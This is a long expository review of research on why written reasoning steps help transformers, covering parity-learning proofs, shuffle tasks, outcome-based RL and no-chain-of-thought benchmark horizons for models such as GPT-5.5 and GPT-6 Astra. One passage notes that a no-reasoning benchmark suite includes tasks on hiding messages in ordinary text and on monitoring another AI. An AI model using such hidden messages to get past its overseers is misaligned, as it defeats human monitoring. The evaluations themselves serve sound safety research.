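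One theorem shows that, when training uses final answers alone and the number of examples is exponentially large, no method based on slightly inaccurate gradients can learn a random secret set in a polynomial number of updates. With polynomially many examples, the proven lower bound on updates is only polynomial. Both results let an adversary choose the gradient errors, which is harsher than ordinary rounding, so they don't rule out every kind of neural network training.

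With the steps, a single update is enough. The proof assumes teacher forcing, which means that during training the model always reads the correct earlier steps, whatever it would have written itself. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of two bits is their product. Let $x_m$ be the token to write and $x_a$ and $x_b$ two earlier tokens. The first gradient contains averages over the $N$ training examples of the form

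$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_m^{(i)}\,x_a^{(i)}\,x_b^{(i)}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the right pair, the average is exactly 1. For any wrong pair, the terms nearly cancel, and with 100,000 examples the average is typically about 0.003. A single large update therefore shifts attention to the right pair at every step. The number of examples has to grow slightly faster than the square of the number of bits.

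Without teacher forcing, mistakes in early steps spoil the later ones. Kim and Suzuki avoid this by running extra unlabelled inputs through the model and blanking out later steps until the results of the earlier ones are informative. The model then learns one level of merging per update, so 32 secret bits take five updates.

They also trained four versions on 64-bit inputs with 8, 16 or 32 secret positions. With 32 positions, the versions with teacher forcing or the consistency check solved the task. Another version had correct labels for every step but used neither aid. It improved on the early steps, then became unstable, and its final answers were never better than guessing.

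The most informative failure was a model that fed its outputs back into itself 31 times, which gave it as much serial depth as the solution needs. It got feedback only on the final answer and learned nothing, so on this task extra depth did not help without feedback on the intermediate steps.

### How many examples the steps save

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows the same contrast in the number of training examples needed. It proves that one layer can compute the secret parity without steps, so expressive power isn't the limit. But learning to do so takes a number of examples exponential in $k$ if training has limited memory and makes only a constant number of passes over the data. With steps, the number grows almost linearly with $n$. These proofs use a simplified transformer and assume that $k$ is only slightly smaller than $n$.

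In experiments with 30 bits, the number of examples needed without steps grew exponentially as $k$ rose from 1 to 4, whatever the number of layers and heads (one to four of each). With 100 bits, a model with one layer and one head couldn't learn four secret positions from 10 million examples. With steps, the same model learned every case up to 100 positions, and the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to $k$.

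Repeating the training data changed the result. With 20 bits and 6 secret positions, most models learned to answer without intermediate steps from 10,000 examples (about 1% of the possible inputs) after up to 1,000 passes. With steps, five passes were enough. More data didn't always help. A four-layer model learned the task from 50,000 examples but failed with a million. In the successful run, attention gradually narrowed to a few positions before accuracy jumped, while in the failed run it stayed spread out.

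Wen and colleagues attribute the benefit of steps to this narrowing of attention, because each written token depends on so few others. They report a similar pattern in the language model Qwen2-7B, whose attention was narrower on school word problems with worked solutions than on the same problems with only the answer. I wouldn't put much weight on that comparison, because their measure takes the narrowest attention at any token, and worked solutions add more tokens to choose from.

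Intermediate steps also help with parity of the whole string, where there is no secret subset of bits to find. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing trains a one-layer transformer to write running parities. It also shows that a model trained on a simpler task, which amounts to checking whether a string's first and last letters match, can compute parity without further training by applying that check repeatedly.

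### Even a linear model can follow a chain

Eran Malach took this idea much further in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023). A linear predictor scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of the earlier ones. It can't compute the parity of two bits $a$ and $b$ directly, because no weighted sum separates 00 and 11 from 01 and 10. But it can first write $c$ = $a$ AND $b$, since $a+b$ exceeds 1.5 only when both bits are 1. The parity is then 1 exactly when

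$$a + b - 2c > 0.5.$$

Any circuit breaks down into simple steps. According to *Position* (2025), Malach's theorem shows that for every function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a dataset from which a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. The same paper conjectures that chains of thought help by splitting a problem into parts that each depend on only a few inputs.

The theorem assumes a dataset in which someone who already knows a method has written out its steps, so it moves the difficulty from the model to the examples. The theorem also makes success with a chain poor evidence about transformers in particular. Malach trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples, and it did about as well as a 7-billion-parameter transformer built for arithmetic. Multiplication is in TC0, so this is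 another task where steps help even though the circuit argument doesn't require them.

### Training on a task that probably needs the steps

None of these parity proofs covers the tasks that the circuit argument is about. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that gradient descent can train a transformer with a fixed number of layers to solve an NC1-complete problem by writing out intermediate steps.

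The model follows one card through a list of shuffles. Each shuffle links two named variables, as in "b = shuffle 1 of a, c = shuffle 2 of b". Given that a is 3, the model writes the value of b, then the value of c. It has one layer and no position encodings, so it finds the next shuffle by its variable name. During training, the small network first learns to apply one shuffle, then attention learns to find the right one.

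How far the model gets beyond its training length depends on the task. For addition modulo a number, training on lists of one and two steps is enough for the model to handle much longer lists. For shuffles, the proof guarantees only that it can handle lists twice as long as those it trained on. Training the model on its own answers to these longer lists, and repeating the process, can extend the length further.

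In the experiments, models trained on lists of length five. For addition modulo 6, their accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to length 160. For five-card shuffles, accuracy soon fell as the lists grew longer, but after three rounds of self-training, on lists of length 10, 20 and 40, it was also nearly perfect at length 160.

Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to distractors, which are wrong shuffles that still give the right answer. Of the 120 shuffles of five cards, 24 move a card from any given place to any other given place, so the model can attend to the wrong shuffle and still answer correctly. Training therefore stops correcting the attention before it becomes precise, and the misplaced attention adds up in a longer list. Distractors can't be the whole explanation for the experiment, though, because in addition modulo 6 a random entry also matches the right one a sixth of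 the time.

The proof has a more serious gap as support for the claim about model size. It shows that training can find a solution with one layer, but not that it can find the narrow models from the earlier constructions. Every variable in a list needs its own name, and the model's width is five times the size of its vocabulary, so longer lists need a wider model.

### Learning to write steps from final answers alone

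Current reasoning models are often trained with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer without specifying the intermediate steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses this kind of training on a task where the model sees two chains of arrows and must name the end of one of them. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer can't solve this task in one pass for every chain length.

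The paper proves that a one-layer model learns to follow the arrows one at a time if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. The required training time grows with the square of the chain's length. If every example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose an untrained model steps forward with probability $1-q$ and otherwise jumps to a random point, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Starting $s$ steps from the end, it is right with probability

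$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-q)^s.$$

If training lowers $q$ from 10% to 9%, accuracy at three steps from the end rises from 86.5% to 87.7%. At 100 steps it rises from 50.001% to 50.004%, and detecting that difference would take hundreds of millions of attempts. Short examples provide a usable signal, and what the model learns from them carries over to longer ones because following an arrow is the same operation at every step.

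The positive result assumes a model with a simplified, linear form of attention. Only some of its weights are trained, and it must already be somewhat more likely to step forward than backward. The proof also excludes examples of intermediate difficulty, although including them did no harm in experiments.

The researchers then trained language models on systems of equations in which each variable may depend on several others, again rewarding only the final answer. They tested every model on the hardest problems:

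| Starting model | Hardest problems only | All difficulties | Easier problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general model | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| A similar model trained on worked solutions to easier problems | 43.2% | 84.8% | 78.7% |

In the first row, the test problems had difficulty 15 and the easier problems went up to 10. In the second, those figures were 20 and 17. Training on very simple problems alone also failed. A model trained only on the hardest problems still got about half of them right, so the effect is much milder than the exponential delay in the theorem. But it is large enough that a reasoning model may fail because of the mix of its training problems, even when it is well able to carry out the right steps.

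### Telling the two explanations apart

Depth and learnability predict different results when an experiment changes one thing at a time:

| Change to the experiment | If steps help by adding depth | If steps help by making learning easier |
|---|---|---|
| Give a one-pass model the intermediate results as labels | It still fails on long inputs | It catches up |
| Give a one-pass model more layers | It handles longer inputs | It improves little |
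| Let the model run the steps, but label only the answer | It succeeds | It still fails |
| Train a one-pass model for longer | It hits the same limit | It eventually succeeds |

For parity, nearly all the results favour learnability as the explanation. Extra layers didn't remove the exponential difficulty of learning parity over secret positions. Running the intermediate steps without labels didn't help either, but longer training did. For parity of the whole string, He and colleagues found that labels alone were enough for most one-pass models to succeed.

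The difficulty with five-card shuffles looks more like a lack of depth. In Li and colleagues' experiments, labels without written steps weren't enough. The one-pass models in He and colleagues' experiments also had labels at every position, but they needed more layers to follow longer lists.

Even so, training didn't find the best use of that depth. The four-layer models followed about 30 shuffles, but four layers of the same width could handle 81 with the route-checking method.

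If circuit depth caused the failures, one-pass models would do much better on solvable groups than on unsolvable groups of the same size. They did well on addition modulo 60 but poorly on the four-card shuffles with a dial, although both groups are solvable. At the lengths in these experiments, whether the order of the elements matters seems to predict failure better than whether the group is solvable.

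## Do large language models show the predicted pattern?

Large language models mostly show the predicted pattern on mathematics. As problems need more operations in a row, accuracy falls sharply when the models answer without writing steps, but barely falls when they write them. A small model that writes its steps also beats a larger one that doesn't. But most of these problems have fewer than ten steps, far below the lengths at which anyone has shown that a deep model must fail, and the newest models solve many of them without a chain of thought.

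### Seven billion parameters with steps, 32 billion without

Kurtulush tested three open models on five benchmarks in 2026. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, ARC-Challenge covers school science, and HumanEval requires short Python functions. In one condition the models had to answer directly, with at most 32 tokens for most benchmarks, 64 for MATH and 256 for HumanEval. In the other they could write up to 2,048 tokens. Each result rests on 800 questions, or 164 for HumanEval. The table gives the percentage of right answers without steps and then with them:

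| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Comparing the small Qwen model with written steps to the large one without them helps assess the claim about model size. The small model scores 51 percentage points higher on GSM8K and 52 higher on MATH, but 3 points lower on MMLU and 4 lower on ARC-Challenge. For these models, writing out steps raised scores much more than quadrupling the parameters did on mathematics, but less on questions that mostly test knowledge.

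When the models answered without writing out any steps, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters and from 28 to 64 layers multiplied the odds of a right answer on GSM8K by about 2.2. If every further increase by the same factors had the same effect, a model would need about 6 trillion parameters and 1,100 layers to match, without written steps, the 91% that the 7-billion-parameter model reached with them.

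Two models are far too few to trust such a line, and newer models don't fit it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that, without chain of thought ("no-CoT"), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 84% and GPT-6 Astra 97% on GSM1k, a more recent set of questions in the style of GSM8K. OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so it almost certainly has far fewer than 1,100 layers. Much of its score must come from something other than depth, most likely better training.

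The comparison also favours chain of thought because all three open models were trained to write out steps, and their training did much less to make them good at answering without them. Kurtulush cites a fairer test from 2021, in which Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The model got 20.6% of the problems right when trained to write its working, but only 5.2% when trained to give the final answer alone.

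### More operations, fewer right answers

If depth is what one forward pass lacks, the gap should widen as problems need more operations in a row. Kurtulush sorted the GSM8K problems by the number of calculator steps in their solutions and the MATH problems by a rough count of equations. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy in per cent was:

| Operations | GSM8K, no steps | GSM8K, steps | MATH, no steps | MATH, steps |
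|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

In the GSM8K column without steps, accuracy is flat up to three operations and then drops. If each operation had the same independent risk of error, accuracy would already have fallen a long way by the third. The pattern looks more like a limit on the number of operations per answer, although the first row has only 48 problems and the last only 14. On MATH, accuracy declines gradually.

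Kurtulush reports a similar decline for HumanEval. Those figures can't be right, because the groups average about 16% without steps, while the same model's overall score in that condition is 62%.

The study tests whether the models had memorised GSM8K by running them on GSM-Symbolic, which keeps each problem's structure but changes the names and numbers. The benefit of writing steps hardly changed, going from 68 to 65 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 54 to 60 for the largest. Memorised answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap.

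I'm still not convinced by Kurtulush's conclusion that architecture causes the gap. Training could also explain it, and the paper acknowledges that the two conditions differ in total computation as well as in whether the model can read back its results. The paper also labels both mathematics benchmarks "P-complete", which stretches the term, since GSM8K problems have two to eight steps by design and a circuit of fixed depth can carry out eight operations in a row. The table does support a looser claim, that one pass through these models reliably completes only a few dependent operations.

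Chains of thought weren't much longer on problems that needed more equations. On MATH, the average chain grew from 558 tokens for problems with one equation to 839 for those with seven or more, so most of the text can't have been a minimal record of intermediate results.

*When Shallow Wins* (2026), by contrast, concludes that writing out reasoning doesn't deepen the computation. Models that wrote their reasoning were ten percentage points more accurate than models that reasoned silently, but a measure of internal reasoning depth differed by only 0.01. However, the circuit argument doesn't predict a difference inside a single pass. The extra depth comes from running many passes in sequence, so a measurement taken within the layers would miss it.

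### Which tasks gain

A much larger body of evidence shows the same split between mathematics and knowledge. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, as Kurtulush recounts, Sprague and colleagues combined results from more than 100 papers with their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chains of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and did little for other tasks. On MMLU, 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

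This agrees with the circuit argument, because calculations, unlike recalling a capital city, have intermediate results that later steps need. But other explanations also fit. Textbooks contain more worked solutions for mathematics than for history, so models have had better examples to learn from. Questions with an equals sign also tend to have exact answers that the model can check in its chain of thought.

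Before the results were complete, Kurtulush had made a stronger prediction, that writing steps would hurt performance on shallow tasks by adding noise. The prediction failed, since writing steps changed MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores by between 0 and +4.6 points across all three models. These two benchmarks are poor tests for any effect, because the models already scored 82% to 95% on ARC-Challenge without steps and had probably been trained on many of the questions.

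The study also reports a correlation of 0.66 between a task's depth and its gain from steps. This mostly restates the difference between two groups of benchmarks, because the analysis assigned one depth value to MMLU and ARC-Challenge and another to the other three. Kurtulush also had another language model classify individual questions by the type of computation they need, and its labels agreed poorly with the study's own.

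Only one result showed clear harm. The smallest model's score on HumanEval fell from 74% to 46% when it explained its approach before writing the code. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 9 points and the largest gained 23. Kurtulush doesn't explain the fall, but points out that generating 256 tokens of code takes more than one forward pass, so the test compares writing code immediately with explaining it first. Code already has intermediate variables, which can hold some of the intermediate results that a chain of thought would. Oddly, the smallest model also outscored the largest by 12 points when both wrote code directly. I suspect the format of the answers affected these scores as much as reasoning did, although Kurtulush had corrected two scoring errors from an earlier version.

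### How much human work fits into an answer without steps?

Accuracy on a fixed benchmark becomes uninformative once models get nearly everything right. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR doesn't limit how much the models write while they work.

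Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), applied the same idea to answers without written reasoning. The work is better known as *Think Fast*, the title of the accompanying paper. It extends Greenblatt's earlier test in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, which used only easy mathematics problems. Ward and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, knowledge, tool use and safety-related tasks such as hiding messages in ordinary text. They used prompts and restricted the output format to keep the models from reasoning in writing before they answered.

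For each model, they fitted a curve that we can write as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{a}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $a$ sets how steeply the curve falls, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

The second measure, the reasoning-token horizon, uses reasoning tokens instead of human minutes. The researchers had o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. They dropped questions it never answered correctly. This measure is closer to the circuit argument because it directly relates a model's success without written steps to the length of the chain another model needed.

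| | Human time | o3-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's 50% horizon | About 3 minutes | About 1,500 |
| Time for the horizon to double | 373 days (95% interval 167–691) | 437 days (341–571) |
| Trend extended to 2028 | About 7 minutes | About 3,700 |
| Trend extended to 2030 | About 25 minutes | About 12,000 |

A model that skips 1,500 tokens of reasoning may be skipping fewer than 1,500 dependent steps, because reasoning models also use tokens to restate the question, explain themselves and check their work. Even a chain without this padding can have many more steps than the computation needs layers. For example, ten layers can replace 1,024 running products.

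Models that write out their reasoning have improved faster. Ward and colleagues cite a doubling time of 182 days for the time horizon on METR's software tasks. Over four years, that rate multiplies the horizon by about 260, while the slower trend, which doubles every 373 days, multiplies it by 15. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and the researchers attribute the difference to written reasoning, which accounts for most of the gains since then.

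That fits the theory well if developers find it easier to lengthen a chain than to increase the serial computation in one pass. However, the two trends come from different tasks, and the interval for the slower one includes 182 days, so the evidence that they differ at all is weaker than the point estimates suggest.

A model can already write a chain of about 1.5 million tokens, as the Sudoku solver described earlier did. The token horizon would have to double ten times from 1,500 tokens before answers without steps could replace chains that long, which would take another twelve years if the trend continued. Nobody has good grounds for extending the trend that far, since the models cover only seven years and their designers changed size, data, training methods and architecture all at once.

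### What a human minute measures

Some of the questions test factual recall, and a person can need a long search to answer one that a model answers without searching. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this, but they included many questions that depend on reasoning and think their main figure tracks reasoning well, though imperfectly.

The human times are also uncertain. Some came from existing records and some from small trials, while Claude Opus 4.7 estimated those for the remaining benchmarks from examples. The trend remains, with a doubling time of 349 days, when the analysis includes only questions with measured times, but the interval runs from 166 to 1,883 days. For GPT-5.5, the 95% interval for the horizon runs from 50 seconds to about an hour.

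The main difficulty in using these results to test the circuit argument is that human time and serial depth are different quantities, and a better estimate of human time would not solve it. A person needs many minutes to add a long column of numbers, but a circuit can do it in very few layers. Following ten links from one fact to the next may take a person only a minute, yet the steps have to happen in order unless the model can merge the links in advance. A rising time horizon therefore shows that models can do more without writing out intermediate steps, but it can't show how much of the improvement comes from longer sequences of dependent steps.

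### GPT-6 Astra nearly exhausts the test

When *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated the measurement on 37 of the benchmarks, Astra got at least 98% on ten of them. GPT-5.5 had done so on four. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the 71,000 samples from a follow-up test with the same settings. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
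|---|---|---|
| Following a series of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles about patterns in coloured grids | 28 | 92 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 64 | 89 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle on a grid | 3 | 15 |

Doing ten lookups in a row is consistent with the theory, because a model with more than ten layers could in principle do one per layer. Sudoku and KenKen often require a search, in which the solver tries a number, follows the consequences and backs up. Astra improved least on Sudoku and still fails most KenKen puzzles, which is roughly what we would expect from the circuit argument. But it also solves only 24% of the crosswords in the suite, which require knowledge as well as a consistent grid.

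The time horizon is unreliable for a model this strong. The fitted curve puts it at 2.5 hours, but the interval runs from 13 minutes to beyond what the tasks can measure. The fitted $a$ is only 0.276, and on a curve that flat, raising accuracy from 50% to 55% doubles the horizon.

To get a usable number, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes, in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. If they instead leave out the benchmarks on which Astra's results don't vary, they get 9 minutes.

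One commenter objected that the upper limit of an hour comes almost entirely from the assumed zeros, and that Astra might well solve half of a new set of two-to-four-hour tasks. The commenter would say only that the horizon, if it exists, is probably "somewhere north of 8 minutes". That seems right to me. Among the 16 benchmarks that each give a usable horizon, the horizons range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a task about monitoring another AI, too wide a range for one number to summarise.

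Even so, the jump is large. Ward and colleagues had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Filler tokens helped Astra further. Writing the numbers 1 to 500 after the question raised its score on competition mathematics by 12 points, and writing 1 to 10 raised it by 2. Since filler adds no serial depth, a shortage of depth can't have caused all of Astra's remaining failures on that benchmark. But on one set of numerical questions about strategy, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points.

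Turning reasoning off doesn't always remove the written steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on a set of interactive games at different levels of reasoning effort. In a setup where the model could carry notes from turn to turn, it scored 35% with reasoning set to "none" and 63% at the maximum. In another, which kept its hidden reasoning state between requests, it scored 97% and 99%. Both the notes and the state can carry intermediate results to the next turn, so neither setup tests what a single pass can do.

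### Adding one link at a time

A cleaner test holds the question fixed and lengthens only the path to the answer. Subramani did this informally with 24 prompts, each run at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Both models had to give the answer as their first token. One group of prompts asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one after whom a certain city's airport is named, and the prompts identified the city in four ways:

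| How the prompt identified the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds one fact to the path, and Astra's accuracy falls each time. Subramani thinks people who know the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes, well within Astra's estimated horizon. He estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five links when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three.

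Accuracy must depend on more than the number of links. Replacing "the Danube" with a description of it lowered accuracy by 8 points, which could be chance with 50 samples per prompt, while replacing "Ulm" lowered it by 42. Every added link requires more depth, but some facts are evidently much harder for the model to retrieve than others.

Running its layers twice may help a model use facts stored in early layers. For example, layer 10 might hold the name of an airport, but the model might not work out which city it needs until layer 20, when it is too late to use the name. If the model runs its layers again, layer 10 can supply the name on the second pass. Subramani suggests that this may be why Astra does so well, even if its total depth has grown little. Raschka, who explains language-model architectures, thinks the reports that Astra loops its layers are very likely right. But he notes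 that OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers, and he credits training methods and data with most of Astra's improvement.

Controlled training runs show that even two-step questions can be hard for language models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained many models from scratch and asked them for a birth year they could find only by first identifying another person. Most did little better than guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, and it mostly disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background. Several changes to the architecture failed to make it reliable.

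No circuit bound can explain that result, because two lookups need very little depth and models of this size have many more layers than that. The models must have failed either to learn to combine the facts or to store them where a second lookup could reach them. The earlier tables also call for caution, since a model may fail a three-step problem for the same reason when it answers without writing out the steps. A chain of thought avoids either problem, because once the model has written the person's name, the second lookup is an ordinary one-link question.

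The same paper points out that better silent reasoning also makes written reasoning more powerful. A model that can reliably take two links per written step could reason twice as far with a chain of the same length.

### Why did steps once help only large models?

Prompting for steps now helps models much smaller than the roughly 100 billion parameters that Wei and colleagues found necessary. Kurtulush's 7-billion-parameter model gained 68 points on GSM8K, although he cites a similar threshold from 2022, about 68 billion parameters for Google's LaMDA.

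The small models of 2022 wrote fluent chains, but general training hadn't taught them to carry out the steps reliably. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it finishes a five-step chain without error 33% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

The size threshold was specific to a method of prompting and a generation of models. Training on worked solutions allowed smaller models to benefit from written steps too. Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model already did so in 2021, a year before the threshold for prompting was reported. The training of every model in Kurtulush's study included step-by-step answers. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters also made good use of written steps in the erasure and reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier.

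Writing steps helped the small and large Qwen models about equally, although the theory might suggest that small models now gain more. On GSM8K, it removed 88% of the 7-billion-parameter model's errors and 90% of the 32-billion-parameter model's. On MATH, it removed 81% for both. The smaller model gained more percentage points on GSM8K, 68 compared with 54, because it started lower and had more room to improve.

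Small models still do worse when the answer depends on information they never stored. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 79% with a chain of thought, below the larger model's 82% without one.
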